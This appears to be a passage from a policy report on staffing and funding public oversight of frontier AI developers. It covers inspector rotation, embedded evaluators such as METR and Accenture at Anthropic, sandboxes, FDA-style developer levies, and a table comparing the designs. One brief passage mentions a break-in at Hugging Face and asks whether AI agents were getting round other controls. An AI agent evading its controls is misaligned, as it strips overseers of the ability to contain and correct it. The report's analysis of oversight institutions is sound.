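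Rotation loses knowledge, because a new inspector needs months to learn how a plant works. Staggered terms reduce the loss. If a team of six serves three-year terms and two people leave each year, four experienced members always remain. At AI companies, where methods change quickly, three years may be a better limit than seven. However, there are few companies to rotate among, and an evaluator who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would know valuable secrets about how OpenAI trains its models. The law would need to punish anyone who disclosed such secrets, as it already punishes disclosing confidential information about banks.

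### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic's chief executive wants something similar for frontier AI. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that every frontier company would have to give them "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Separately, government agencies or organisations they license would test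 the models, and the government could block a release or even the training of an internal model.

Such access would have been useful before the break-in at Hugging Face. An evaluator at OpenAI might have heard about the 4 July outage that day, whether or not any law required a report, and could have asked whether agents were getting round other controls.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access without waiting for a law. It said that evaluators should understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

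METR had already been working inside Anthropic for two months, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. It spent 11 weeks there from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a person-year of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied its models free of charge. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

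No outsider could have made that estimate from a system card, but readers cannot check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep secrets from competitors. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. A public regulator could improve on this arrangement fairly easily, because its staff could read the full evidence under a duty of secrecy and vouch for the conclusions to the legislature.

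In the newsletter *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and METR is too close to the people it examines. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The criticism about authority is the strongest, because bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR worked at Anthropic by invitation. METR's disclosure of the redactions is some evidence of its independence. Legislation of the kind Amodei proposes would answer the criticism about authority only if it also stopped companies from choosing and removing their own evaluators.

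Who should pay embedded evaluators is also unsettled. In September Anthropic engaged the consulting firm Accenture as another embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Their combined spending would be at least $400 million a year, more than four times AISI's budget. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping clients use AI, including Anthropic's models. Spending on this scale could train many new evaluators, but it may also draw experienced ones away from public bodies.

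A public team would be cheap by comparison, though recruiting suitable people would be harder than funding them. Six evaluators at each of five developers would make a team of 30, which would cost about $10.5 million a year at AISI's cost per employee.

Officials can also learn by working alongside companies outside inspections. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that similar schemes in finance may improve supervisors' ability to judge new technology, but that they take a lot of staff time and there is little research on their effects. The Act's sandboxes are for high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, so they would teach officials little about frontier models.

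### Making developers pay

Regulated companies, rather than taxpayers, can pay for public inspectors. Nuclear operators' fees cover nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, and banks pay for their federal examiners. These fees are compulsory, unlike Anthropic's payments to Accenture.

The best-known levy pays for reviewing medicines. By the early 1990s, American drug makers were complaining that the FDA took more than two years to review a typical new drug because it had too few reviewers. Under a 1992 law, companies began paying annual fees and a fee with each application. Congress also required its own funding to stay above a minimum, so that fees could not simply replace tax money. The FDA's drug review staff grew from about 1,300 in 1992 to roughly 2,300 in 2001. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. In fiscal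 2025 the fee for a full application was $4.3 million, and company fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

The FDA's fee-funded hiring is the strongest evidence for any of these designs that a public body can expand a technical workforce by more than half and keep it. Critics say the FDA now depends on the industry. Congress renews the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with drug makers, including review deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If Carpenter and colleagues were right, the harm came from the deadlines companies obtained in return for the fees, and a levy can be imposed without such deadlines.

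A levy on frontier developers could avoid the bargain if its rate were set in permanent law, with no promises about speed. A levy of 0.2% of revenue on five developers with revenues of $10 billion each would raise the $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte has suggested for CAISSI. The EU's fee for supervising large online platforms is capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. AI developers can be very large and still make losses, which is a good reason to charge them by revenue or by the computing power they use. Because only a handful of companies would pay, losing one to bankruptcy or departure would cut the budget sharply, so the agency would also need a reserve fund.

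The table compares the designs on the four shortages. "Thin" means nobody has tried the design on frontier AI for long, or nobody has measured its results well.

| Design | People | Information | Time | Authority | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire and special pay | Yes, if there is a budget | No | Saves perhaps two weeks per hire | No | Fair on recruitment, thin on keeping people |
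| University exchanges | Yes, for two to four years | No | A little | No | Thin for AI |
| Privately funded fellowships | Yes, for a year or two | No | Quick answers for one office | No | Good on numbers placed, thin on results |
| US Tech Force | Yes, but mostly for other work | No | No | No | Thin: half its first target |
| Tech Force Reserve | Part-time | No | Yes, in emergencies | No | Thin: only a proposal |
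| National AI Laboratory | Yes | Only with developers' consent | Slow to start, then faster | No | Good in other fields, thin for AI |
| New expert agency | Yes, if funded | Yes, if the law says so | Slow to start | Yes | Mixed in other fields, thin for AI |
| Public inspectors on site | Needs them first | Yes | Yes | Yes, through their agency | Long but mixed record, thin for AI |
| Private evaluators inside companies | Borrows them | Yes, but the company may redact it | Yes | None without a law | Thin: a few months at one company |
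| Levy on developers | Pays for them | No | Indirectly, through more staff | No | Strong for medicines, thin for AI |
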